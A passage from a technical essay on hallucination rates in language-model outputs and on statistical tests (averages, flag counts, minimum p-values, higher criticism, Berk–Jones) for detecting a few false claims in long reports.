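OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses the same three sets. Sol, the larger of the two updated models, had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. The rate for Luna, the smaller model, was over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% lower on the others. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that the share of responses to the medical, legal and financial prompts with at least one error fell by about 68% for Sol and 62% for Luna.

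These are large improvements, and here the response measure improved about as much as the claim measure. Shorter answers may have helped. On HealthBench, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, compared with 1,922 for GPT-5.5 Instant, though Sol's were slightly longer on the clinicians' version.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) no longer reports a claim rate alongside a response rate. OpenAI tested Astra only on conversations that users had flagged, and measured whether each response contained any error and whether it repeated the specific error the user had flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it had little time to reason. Without a claim rate or a count of claims, one can't tell how much of that improvement comes from more accurate claims and how much from fewer claims.

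| Model | Prompts | What counts as a flawed response | Claim rate too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Typical ChatGPT use | At least one major error | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Typical ChatGPT use | At least one major error | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | User-flagged errors | Any error | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 update | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | Any error | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | User-flagged errors | Any error | No |

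OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a more widely quoted figure for Astra, 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post also describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two scores. The benchmark therefore appears to cover what the model tells users about itself, so the 4.2% shouldn't be compared with GPT-5's 4.5%.

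Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed that figure to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told her that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test and omitted even the number of items.

### What happens as answers get longer

The system cards compare different models, whereas Zhao and colleagues varied how much one model, GPT-4o, wrote. The share of wrong statements rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 between 100 and 500 words. If the number of statements grows in proportion to the number of words, a text five times as long contains about eight times as many wrong statements for descriptions and nearly nine times as many for biographies. The number of wrong statements then grows roughly as n^1.3, where n is the number of statements. In the model of rare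 signals that Jin and Ke study, the exponent is below 1.

Zhao and colleagues considered three possible causes. Under error propagation, an early mistake leads to later ones. Under the long-context explanation, the model becomes less accurate because it has more preceding text to process. Under what they call facts exhaustion, the model uses up the facts it can state reliably and moves on to ones it is more likely to get wrong. They found that facts exhaustion was the main cause.

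This finding limits how far the trend should be extended. Expanding a biography from one page to five requires increasingly obscure details about one person. A 50-page market report can cover a new company on each page, starting with well-known facts each time, so its error rate might stay flat. The drug report is probably closer to the biography, because a model can state only a limited number of facts about one drug accurately.

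Evidence on much longer texts comes from fiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026), a benchmark of contradictions in long stories written by language models, found that the number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length. Contradictions are only a partial proxy for false claims. A contradiction needs two statements, and a story ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs that could conflict, so roughly proportional growth means that any given pair is less likely to conflict in a longer story. This effect has no obvious counterpart for single false claims. A factual report can also be wrong without contradicting itself, as when the drug report wrongly gives the maximum dose as 80 mg on every page. Finally, invented details in a story are not false claims about the world, so a model can fail at fiction by forgetting what it wrote while still having a good memory for facts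 from its training.

### A fixed share or a fixed number

The evidence suggests that long outputs contain a fixed share of false claims, perhaps a slowly rising one, rather than a fixed number. Only the experiment by Zhao and colleagues varied length under controlled conditions, and it clearly rules out a fixed number for GPT-4o between 100 and 500 words. The results for the stories, which are longer, also suggest that the number grows with length. So do those for GPT-5.5, whose extra claims seem to have offset most of its gain in accuracy per claim. Grading errors could exaggerate the pattern somewhat, since a grader that wrongly flags a steady share of true claims will report more errors in longer texts.

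This is an extrapolation for current models and reports of thousands of words, and it describes only averages. If errors cluster, a particular long report may contain none or dozens, even when the average grows steadily with length.

A report may contain few errors even if a fixed share of its claims is false, because that share can be very small. The table gives the chance that a report contains at least one false claim if errors are independent.

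| Share of claims that are false | 10 claims | 100 claims | 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 37% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If 0.1% of claims are false, a report of 1,000 claims contains one false claim on average, so checking it is much like looking for a single error planted by an experimenter. This situation becomes more common as models become more accurate, but skipping the check still isn't safe. For 95% of 100-claim reports to have no false claims, no more than about one claim in 1,950 could be false.

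## Why averages and simple alarms weaken with length

### How a mean dilutes a few errors

The most obvious way to turn a hundred claim scores into one decision is to average them. To see how well an average detects a few false claims, we can rescale the suspicion scores so that true claims average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and assume that false claims average μ with the same spread. If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC of 0.90 that Obeso and colleagues' best probe reached corresponds to a μ of about 1.8.

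Now add up the n scores. For a clean report the sum averages 0. The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. Replacing K true claims with false ones raises the sum by Kμ. The flawed report therefore lies

Kμ/√n

standard deviations above the average clean one. The mean is the sum divided by n, which shrinks the shift and the standard deviation equally, so the same ratio applies to it. I.e. the shift in the mean itself is only Kμ/n, and what matters is how that compares with the mean's random variation of 1/√n.

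We call this ratio the signal. A gate that is allowed to hold back one clean report in twenty needs a threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the clean average. At that threshold, a signal of 1.64 gives 50% power, and a signal of 2.5 gives about 80%. The table applies this to the drug report, which has two false claims in 100, with μ at 1.8 (own arithmetic).

| Claims | Signal and power, two false claims | Signal and power, 2% false claims |
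|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36, 10% | 0.36, 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.11, 6% | 1.15, 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.04, 5% | 3.62, 98% |

If the number of false claims, K, stays fixed as n grows, the gate's power falls towards 5%, the same as if it held one report in twenty at random. If false claims instead make up a fixed share of all claims, K grows in proportion to n, so the signal grows with √n.

The mean becomes better at detecting false claims as n grows only if K grows faster than √n. If K grows as n^(1 − ϑ), the signal is μ × n^(½ − ϑ), which for a fixed μ grows when ϑ is below ½ and shrinks when it is above. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) describes signals rarer than √n as "too small to be noticeable in any sum". *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) reviews the known detection limits for signals more numerous than √n. These limits fall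 exactly where Kμ/√n stops growing, so as n grows, no other test can detect signals too weak for the mean.

When a model makes few errors, averaging needs very long reports to detect them, even if errors grow faster than the length of the text, as GPT-4o's did. With μ at 1.8, averaging reaches 80% power when a report has about 14 false claims in 100, 43 in 1,000 or 137 in 10,000. A model that gets 4.5% of its claims wrong reaches that level at about 930 claims, but a model with a 0.8% error rate needs about 29,000 and one with a 0.1% error rate needs about 1.9 million. Averaging does work on shorter reports if errors cluster, because a 100-claim report with 45 false claims has a signal of about 8.

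These figures also assume that the average score of clean reports is known exactly. If 2% of claims are false, the mean rises by only 0.036 standard deviations of a single claim's score. A clean report about an obscure drug could easily average that much higher than the clean reports used to set the threshold, and more text would not help distinguish this increase from one caused by false claims.

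Averages are much better at estimating accuracy, which is what most benchmarks use them for. Dividing the mean score by μ gives an estimate of K/n, with a typical error of 1/(μ√n). At 1,000 claims, the error is about 1.7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a report that is 90% accurate from one that is 98% accurate. The error shrinks with length, but only as 1/√n, while the share made up by two false claims shrinks as 1/n, so the same average is too imprecise to distinguish 99.8% from 100%. The mean could therefore beat the minimum in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues and still be a poor alarm.

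### Counting flags

Suppose a checker returns only verdicts, with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f. A clean report gets nf flags on average, with a variance of nf(1 − f). Each false claim adds s − f flags, because it replaces a true claim that the checker might have flagged anyway. The signal in the count is

K(s − f)/√(nf(1 − f))

Take a checker with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, which sounds good, and a report with three false claims.

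| Claims | Average flags, clean report | Standard deviation | Extra flags from three false claims | Signal | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.55 | 3.7 | 80% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 2.55 | 1.2 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 2.55 | 0.4 | 8% |

The power figures come from exact or nearly exact binomial probabilities. The threshold is the smallest whole number of flags that no more than one clean report in twenty reaches. The checker is equally accurate at every length and finds 2.7 of the three false claims on average. But in a report with 1,000 claims, those correct flags are mixed with about 50 false alarms, a number that varies by about seven from one report to the next.

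The statistician John Tukey used the same calculation in the 1970s. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) retells his story of a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey's statistic is the signal formula with the observed excess of flags as the numerator, and here it equals −0.43. He suggested taking a body of tests seriously when the statistic reaches about 2.

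The formula also shows that, at 1,000 claims, lowering the false-alarm rate strengthens the signal much more than raising the sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the signal only from 0.37 to 0.41. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises it to 1.2, and cutting it to 0.05% raises it to 3.8. At 0.05%, a clean report of 1,000 claims gets an average of 0.5 flags, the same as a clean report of ten claims at 5%.

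Real checkers can fall well short of s = 0.9. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini check each claim against European clinical guidelines. They ran the check three times with each of four ways of retrieving evidence, then audited all 606 flags by hand. A single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the hallucinations that the audit confirmed. Depending on the retrieval method, 44.7% to 50.6% of the flags were real hallucinations.

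That sensitivity could be too high, since the audit covered only claims that the checker had flagged at least once. However, a doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts, which gave an estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). Applying that rate to the 14,274 accepted claims gives a sensitivity of about 39%, in line with the audit, and a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%. With these values, three false claims give signals of 2.3, 0.7 and 0.2 at 10, 100 and 1,000 claims. The lower false-alarm rate makes up for only some of the lost sensitivity.

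### When one flag is enough to raise the alarm

If three extra flags disappear in a count, a cautious editor might turn to the any-flag rule, which has the opposite problem. The formula for the chance of at least one error in a report also works for false alarms. If these are independent, the gate wrongly holds a clean report with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

At f = 0.05, this is 40% for ten claims and 99% for 100. The rule would catch almost every flawed report of 100 claims, but only because it would hold almost every report of that length.

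The rule is reasonable for very short lists. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of checking claims against documents, tried it on claims split into two to four smaller facts, counting a claim as supported only if all its facts were. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's results and had mixed effects on smaller checkers. At f = 0.05, two to four facts would give a false-alarm rate of 10% to 19% per claim, which is tolerable if splitting also helps the checker find more errors.

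For a gate to hold back only one clean report in twenty, the false-alarm rate per claim has to be about 0.05/n, where n is the number of claims in the report. That is one in 2,000 for a report of 100 claims and one in 20,000 for a report of 1,000. A checker that returns only verdicts usually can't be adjusted that finely. If it returns scores, the gate can use a stricter threshold for longer reports, but it will then miss false claims whose scores are only moderately suspicious.

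### The minimum and the geometric mean

With a threshold that depends on n, the any-flag rule becomes a test of the minimum confidence, or equivalently of the smallest p-value. The geometric mean lies between this and the ordinary mean. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, put all three in one family:

M_r = ((p₁^r + … + pₙ^r)/n)^(1/r)

Setting r to 1 gives the ordinary mean of the p-values. As r approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as r goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. The lower r is, the more the smallest p-values count.

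None of these averages is a valid p-value on its own. Vovk and Wang show that multiplying the ordinary mean by 2, the geometric mean by e (about 2.72) or the minimum by the number of claims (the Bonferroni correction) produces a valid one, no matter how the claims depend on each other. Suppose one false claim among 100 has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other 99 have p-values typical of true claims. The three combined p-values are then about 0.99, 0.92 and 0.01, so only the corrected minimum raises the alarm. In a report of 1,000 claims, the same false claim would give a corrected minimum of 0.1, which is too high to raise the alarm.

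The multiplier for the geometric mean is very conservative because it allows for any kind of dependence between claims. For independent claims, the geometric mean is equivalent to Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values and has an exact threshold. The next table therefore compares the three rules for independent claims, each with a threshold that holds one clean report in twenty. The reports contain three false claims, either moderately suspicious (μ = 1.8) or very suspicious (μ = 4, an AUROC of 0.998). The "mean" is the mean of the normal scores from the first subsection. The figures for the geometric mean are approximate.

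| False claims | Claims | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1.8 | 10 | 53% | 69% | 55% |
| μ = 1.8 | 100 | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| μ = 1.8 | 1,000 | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| μ = 4 | 10 | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| μ = 4 | 100 | 33% | 85% | 99% |
| μ = 4 | 1,000 | 10% | 24% | 91% |

When false claims stand out clearly, the minimum keeps most of its power at lengths where the mean has lost nearly all of it, but all three rules fail on long reports if the false claims stand out only moderately.

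The geometric mean fails for the same reason as the mean and the count. All three average a fixed function of each claim's score: the score itself, a 0-or-1 flag, or the logarithm of the p-value. For any such function, let d be the difference between its averages for false and true claims, divided by its standard deviation for true claims. The signal is then Kd/√n. At μ = 4, d is 4.0 for the score, 4.3 for a flag at f = 0.05 and 9.8 for the logarithm. A better function therefore increases the signal by a constant factor, but the signal is still divided by √n. Donoho and Jin prove that Fisher's method can't separate flawed from clean lists when fewer than √n claims are false and μ is no larger than √(2 ln n).

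That last quantity is roughly the highest score to expect among n true claims, and it explains why the minimum behaves differently. It grows slowly, from 3.0 at 100 claims to 3.7 at 1,000 and 4.3 at 10,000. A single false claim that scores well above this level can be detected from its score alone. Detecting it with the ordinary mean would require μ to be on the order of √n, or 100 for a report of 10,000 claims. Squaring the scores before adding them, as in the analysis of variance, reduces this to n^(1/4), according to Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*. For the same report, that is still 10, compared with 4.3 when using the largest score.

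One weakness of the minimum is that it depends on a single score, so one true claim scored too low can make an accurate text look false. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, describe a similar problem with the probabilities a model gives to its own tokens. Averaging them over a response can hide a short error, while the lowest one may only mark a rare but correct name. They instead average over each pair of neighbouring words and take the lowest pair. On human-labelled answers, this did better than either the full average or the single lowest probability, but its AUROC was still only about 0.59.

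Dependence between claims also affects which rule works best. In simulations by Vovk and Wang, the minimum did best when tests were nearly independent, and averages did best when the tests were very similar. But every test had the same signal, so the simulations don't show how the rules compare when only three claims in 1,000 are false.

When detectors use the geometric mean, they usually apply it to raw confidence scores instead of p-values. With raw scores, one true claim with a confidence of almost 0 can make the result misleadingly low, as it can with the minimum.

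### What yes/no verdicts throw away

With μ = 4 and 1,000 claims, a test on the smallest p-value has a power of 91%. Converting the same scores to verdicts, with a threshold that flags 5% of true claims, catches 99% of false claims, but a gate that counts the flags has a power of about 8%. The gate counts a dose with a p-value of 0.00001 the same as a harmless middle name with a p-value of 0.04.

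No other statistic can recover the difference. If every claim is equally likely to be false, the probability of a particular pattern of flags depends only on the number of flags, whether or not the report is clean. The best possible test must therefore use the count. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin, 2013) proves a version of this for data with one yes/no result for each of n items. The count works when the number of signals is sufficiently larger than √n, and below √n every test is powerless, however strong the signals are. The paper assumes that half of the items without a signal give a "yes", but the argument about patterns holds for any fixed false-alarm rate.

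A gate can do better if it has other information about the claims. For example, if doses and citations are wrong more often than general statements, it should give their flags more weight. It can also check each claim several times and use the number of flags as a rough score. Masimov and colleagues found that 56% of the distinct claims their checker flagged with all four retrieval methods were real hallucinations, compared with 26% of those it flagged with only one.

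Flagging a claim if any of three runs flags it raised the share of confirmed hallucinations caught from about 40% to between 71% and 80%, but this method also collects the false alarms of all three runs. Recording how many runs flagged each claim preserves more information.

Mukherjee and colleagues show that when fewer than about √n of n items contain a signal, every test is powerless if the number of checks per item is much smaller than ln n. If the number is much larger, tests can detect sufficiently strong signals. For 1,000 claims, ln n is about 7, but the result is about very long lists and doesn't translate directly into a number of runs. The repeated checks must also be independent, and they aren't if a checker misreads the same guideline table in every run.

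## Higher criticism and the limit of detection

The mean and minimum scores of a report can both miss a small number of false claims. Suppose a report of 10,000 claims contains 50 false ones, all moderately suspicious. They barely move the mean, and the minimum, which uses only the most suspicious claim, may well come from a true one. The report may still contain more fairly suspicious claims than chance would produce, and higher criticism looks for this excess. How much it can improve on the mean and minimum depends on how well any test could do.

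### A model of rare false claims

Statisticians study this limit with a sparse mixture model. In a clean report, every suspicion score comes from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a flawed report, each score comes from N(0,1) with probability 1 − ε and from N(μ,1) with probability ε. This is the set-up behind the earlier power tables, except that the number of false claims now varies randomly around nε.

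The model then ties the rarity and the strength of the signal to the length of the list:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n)

where log is the natural logarithm. The last column of the table gives the values for the drug report, with a checker whose AUROC is 0.90 (own arithmetic).

| Symbol | Meaning for claims and checkers | Drug report |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of claims | 100 |
| ε | Share of claims that are false | 0.02 |
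| β | Rarity of false claims: 1 means about one per report, ½ means about √n | 0.85 |
| μ | How far the checker raises the score of a false claim | 1.8 |
| r | Strength of the signal, relative to the highest score expected from true claims | 0.35 |

The exponent β is the same as the earlier ϑ. The highest score among n true claims is about √(2 log n), so at r = 1 a typical false claim scores as high as the most suspicious true one. At r = ¼, a typical false claim scores half as high.

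These formulas keep the problem hard at every length. With a fixed μ and a fixed share of false claims, any sensible test would succeed on a long enough report. Here false claims become rarer as the report grows, while their scores rise just fast enough that detection can still be possible.

### The detection boundary

Ingster and Jin independently found where that chance ends, as Kotekal (2021) recounts in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*. For a given rarity β, the strength r has to exceed

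- β − ½, if β is between ½ and ¾
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between ¾ and 1

Above this line, some test has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that both approach zero as n grows. Below it, the two rates add up to almost 1 for every test, so no test does much better than holding reports at random. If β is below ½, there are more than √n false claims, and adding up the scores works well.

The boundary is easier to read in terms of K, the number of false claims. Since K is about n^(1 − β), the required shift μ is

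- √(2 log(√n/K)), if K is between n^(1/4) and √n
- √(2 log n) − √(2 log K), if K is below n^(1/4)

The second expression comes from the highest of the K false scores, which is about μ + √(2 log K). If that is above √(2 log n), the most suspicious claim in the report is probably false, and the minimum-confidence test finds it. Donoho and Jin proved in 2004 that this test needs the same shift, √(2 log n) − √(2 log K), however many false claims there are. It therefore matches the best possible test when K is below n^(1/4) but needs a larger shift than that test when K is between n^(1/4) and √n. The next table shows the difference (own arithmetic).

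| Claims | False claims | Shift needed by the best test | Shift needed by the largest-score test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 5 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1.18 | 1.49 |

In theory, a more sophisticated test has no advantage over using the largest score when a text contains two false claims. An advantage appears when a long report contains a few dozen.

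In that middle range, Donoho and Jin show that the best place to look for an excess of scores is near 2μ, even though false claims are most common near μ. Both kinds of claim are rare that far out, but true claims become rare much faster as scores rise. One of their simulations had a million scores, of which 1,000 came from signals with μ = 2.04. About 22 of the other scores should exceed 4.08 by chance, give or take five. The signals add about 21 more, an excess of more than four standard deviations, whereas they shift the mean of all the scores by only two of its standard deviations. The largest score is less useful. If a test may raise a false alarm on one clean list in twenty, the largest score must exceed about 5.3 to trigger it, which happens in only about 43% of lists with these signals (own arithmetic).

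### Why no test works below the boundary

To show that no possible test can work, we use the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of the observed scores if K randomly placed claims are false, divided by their probability if none are. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test raises the alarm when L is large. L averages 1 over clean reports. If its variance V is close to zero, L is close to 1 for almost every one of them, and the scores contain almost no evidence either way.

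For a small number of false claims, V is approximately

K²(e^(μ²) − 1)/n

In terms of β and r, V behaves like n^(1 − 2β + 2r), which shrinks to zero when r is below β − ½. This gives the first half of the boundary. Most of V comes from scores near 2μ. When r is above ¼, 2μ is higher than √(2 log n), and a report of n claims almost never contains such scores. V then overstates the evidence, and leaving them out of the calculation gives the second half of the boundary.

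Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, generalise the result to many kinds of score, not only normally distributed ones. They use the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to compare the distribution of a single score in clean reports with its distribution in flawed ones. If the squared distance shrinks more slowly than 1/n, then n scores are enough to tell the reports apart, but not if it shrinks faster.

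The variance V also gives a limit for reports of ordinary length, which the boundary does not. If a test holds a share α of clean reports, its power can't exceed α + √(α(1 − α)V). The table applies this limit to reports with two false claims, μ = 1.8 and α = 5%, assuming every pair of claims is equally likely to be the false pair (own arithmetic).

| Claims | Power of the mean | Power of the minimum | Upper limit for any test |
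|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13% | 23% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 6% | 7% |

With an AUROC of 0.90, no way of combining the scores will reliably detect two false claims in a report of 100, let alone one of 1,000. A better statistic could raise the power from 18% to 28% at most. Exceeding that limit requires better evidence, such as scores from a more accurate checker or knowledge of which claims are more likely to be wrong.

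The row for 100 claims also shows that the boundary is only a rough guide for short lists. A shift of 1.8 is close to the boundary of 1.86, yet a gate would still miss at least 72% of such reports.

### Higher criticism step by step

The count of flagged claims depends on a cut-off that someone has to choose in advance. Higher criticism tries all of them:

1. Turn each claim's suspicion score into a p-value, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Call the i-th smallest p₍ᵢ₎.
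2. Use each p₍ᵢ₎ in the smaller half of the list as a cut-off. The report has i claims at or below it, and chance alone would produce about n × p₍ᵢ₎.
3. Divide the excess by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis: HCᵢ = (i − n p₍ᵢ₎)/√(n p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))
4. Take the largest HCᵢ, and raise the alarm if it exceeds a critical value.

Sorting takes most of the computing time, which is negligible even for a million claims.

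Tukey's test, which compared 11 significant results with an expected 12.5, applies step 3 at a single cut-off of 5%. He introduced it in notes for a course at Princeton in 1976. The name "higher criticism" comes from a school of Biblical scholarship. According to Donoho and Jin, Brožek and Tiede had used the same statistic earlier without that name. In 2004, Donoho and Jin maximised the statistic over all cut-offs and proved what this achieves.

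They proved that in this model, wherever r is above the detection boundary, the power of higher criticism approaches 100% as n grows. The power of the likelihood ratio L does too, but higher criticism needs only the p-values, whereas computing L also requires knowing how many claims are false and how suspicious they look, information a gate doesn't have.

At a single cut-off, the value for a clean report exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time, but the maximum over all cut-offs is often much higher, so the critical value comes from simulation. Each run generates n random numbers between 0 and 1 and computes the maximum. The critical value is the one that only 5% of 100,000 runs exceed. Donoho and Jin reported 4.77 for 1,000 p-values in their 2015 review, and 4.75 for 125,000. The critical value rises to about 10 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and to about 30 at 0.1%.

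The smallest p-value causes most of this. In a clean report, the chance that HC₁ alone exceeds a large t is about 1/t², which falls slowly as t grows. At t = 4.8 it is about 4%, most of the 5% that the gate allows (own arithmetic).

Donoho and Jin therefore often recommend a variant, HC⁺, which skips cut-offs of 1/n or less. Its critical values for 1,000 p-values are much lower, at 3.17 for the 5% level and 3.95 for the 1% level. The smallest p-values still count towards i at the later cut-offs, but how small they are no longer affects the statistic. At a cut-off of about 1/n, the statistic is roughly i − 1, so it takes about five suspicious claims to pass 3.17. If a report has one false claim with a p-value of one in a billion and the rest are unremarkable, HC⁺ is about 1 and the gate releases the report.

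That makes HC⁺ a bad choice for finding one or two errors. Qiu (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*. Leaving out the smallest cut-offs severely reduces power when signals are very rare, while leaving out the larger ones reduces it only slightly when signals are moderately rare.

### Two reports of 100 claims

Two invented reports contain 100 claims each. In case A, five claims have a p-value of 0.001, and the other 95 have p-values spread evenly at 1/96, 2/96 and so on. In case B, six claims have a p-value of 0.01, and the other 94 have p-values spread evenly at 1/95, 2/95 and so on. A clean report of the same length would have, on average, 0.1 claims at or below 0.001 and one at or below 0.01.

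The Bonferroni test in the table raises the alarm if any p-value is at or below 0.05/n. *Multiple testing* (2026) also describes Šidák's version, which assumes independence and allows a slightly higher cut-off of 1 − 0.95^(1/n). For 100 claims, that is 0.000513 instead of 0.0005, which does not change the results here. All the figures in the table were calculated for this report. The critical value of 4.8 comes from an approximation by Li and Siegmund (2014) given in *Higher criticism*, and the critical value for HC⁺ is estimated from longer lists.

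| Test | Alarm at the 5% level | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, in standard deviations | above 1.64 | 1.5, no alarm | 1.4, no alarm |
| Bonferroni, smallest p-value | 0.0005 or less | 0.001, no alarm | 0.01, no alarm |
| Higher criticism | above about 4.8 | 15.5, alarm | 5.8, alarm |
| HC⁺ | above about 3.1 | 4.9, alarm | 5.8, alarm |
| Fisher's method | above 234 | 255, alarm | 239, alarm |

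In case A, higher criticism peaks at the fifth p-value, where the excess is 4.9 claims and the standard deviation is only 0.32. In case B it peaks at the seventh, because the first of the evenly spread p-values, 1/95, is just above 0.01 and adds to the count. HC⁺ can't use 0.001 as a cut-off in case A, so the first p-value it can use is the sixth. This weakens the evidence by two-thirds but still leaves enough.

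The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which selects individual claims, would pick out the five in case A and none in case B.

Fisher's method, the version of the geometric mean with an exact threshold, also flags both reports, so these two cases don't show that higher criticism is needed. Higher criticism has an advantage over Fisher's method in longer reports. Suppose eight claims in a report of 1,000 have a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have evenly spread p-values. Fisher's method gives 2,088, below its threshold of 2,105, so it misses the report, as do the mean and the Bonferroni test. Higher criticism gives 8.0, far above its threshold of 4.77 (own arithmetic). The other 992 claims add noise to Fisher's sum, but very few of them have p-values near 0.001.

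The cases are also easier to detect than real reports would be. Real false claims don't all receive the same p-value, and a checker with μ = 1.8 would give a false claim a p-value of 0.001 or less only about 10% of the time.

### Berk–Jones and the average likelihood ratio

Higher criticism treats the number of claims below each cut-off as if it were normally distributed. This is a poor approximation when the expected number is 0.1. The Berk–Jones statistic, which Berk and Jones proposed in 1979, measures the same excess with a likelihood ratio instead. For each i with p₍ᵢ₎ below i/n, it computes

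i log(i/(n p₍ᵢ₎)) + (n − i) log((1 − i/n)/(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

and takes the largest value. Li and Siegmund double it and take the square root, which puts it on a similar scale to higher criticism. On that scale the 5% critical value for 400 claims is 2.90, and it rises only to about 3.5 at the 1% level. Cases A and B score 5.4 and 3.9, so Berk–Jones flags both (own arithmetic).

Donoho and Jin proved that the Berk–Jones test reaches the same detection boundary as higher criticism, but the two tests can differ a lot in power on reports of realistic length. Li and Siegmund simulated the power of both tests with false claims that were scattered at random and almost equally suspicious.

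| Claims | False claims, on average | Typical shift μ | False-alarm rate | Higher criticism | HC⁺ | Berk–Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 4.0 | 5% | 91% | 51% | 87% |
| 400 | 40 | 1.5 | 5% | 54% | 73% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 4.0 | 1% | 85% | 43% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1.5 | 1% | 19% | 81% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 15 | 3.0 | 1% | 53% | 55% | 62% |

Higher criticism does slightly better when there are only four or five false claims, and much worse when there are many weak ones. Li and Siegmund attribute this to higher criticism getting most of its power from the smallest p-value. Berk–Jones is never far from the best of the three, so it looks like the safer choice for a gate when the kind of errors is unknown, especially at a strict false-alarm rate.

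The rows with 40 and 80 false claims are not really rare-signal problems, since both counts are above √n. A plain mean of the scores would have about 90% power in both, more than any of the three special tests. With four false claims among 400, the mean would have only about 20% power (own arithmetic).

*The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (Walther, 2011) found the same pattern with 10,000 and a million scores. Higher criticism did better than Berk–Jones when β was above about ¾ and worse when it was below. Walther's statistic averages the likelihood ratios over the cut-offs instead of taking the largest. It gives half the weight to the smallest p-value and divides the other half among the rest, with less weight for larger p-values. In the simulations, it matched the better of the two older tests at both ends of the β range. It also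 flags cases A and B.

### When false claims are not equally suspicious

In the standard model, every error raises a claim's suspicion score by the same amount, μ, but real errors vary in how much they raise it. A checker with access to the prescribing information should give the wrong maximum dose a very high score, while a subtly overstated benefit might score no higher than a true claim.

*Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (Li and Fithian, 2020) shows that this variation removes most of the theoretical case for higher criticism. If the shifts follow a distribution in which very large values are at least as common as under a normal distribution, the largest-score test reaches the best possible boundary for any number of false claims below about √n. A few false claims then stand out enough to be detected individually, and the moderately suspicious ones add little evidence.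 When the shifts vary even more widely, HC⁺ can lose all of its power.

Li and Fithian also ran simulations with 50,000 scores. Higher criticism was no more powerful than the largest-score test where that test was optimal in theory. When higher criticism did better than the largest-score test, there were usually so many signals that the chi-squared test, which adds up the squared scores, did better still. Li and Fithian suggest a hybrid that splits the allowed false alarms equally between the largest-score and chi-squared tests. The hybrid performed well at every level of signal rarity they tried.

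Higher criticism beats the largest-score test only in a narrow range, between n^(1/4) and √n false claims, and this advantage matters only if the false claims are about equally suspicious. This is a serious objection to using it for reports. The largest-score test also identifies the claim that caused an alarm, which is useful in practice. Higher criticism is still useful as a second test when errors are likely to be similar, for example when a model gets many figures slightly wrong in the same way.

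Other papers change the model in ways that matter for checkers:

- Cai and Wu proved that higher criticism reaches the boundary for a wide class of distributions. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that such results still assume a known distribution of scores for true claims, which a real checker would have to estimate.
- Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, found an exception. If true claims occasionally get extremely high scores, so that the tail follows a power law, higher criticism misses the boundary. A scan statistic, which looks for a cluster of scores within any interval, reaches it.
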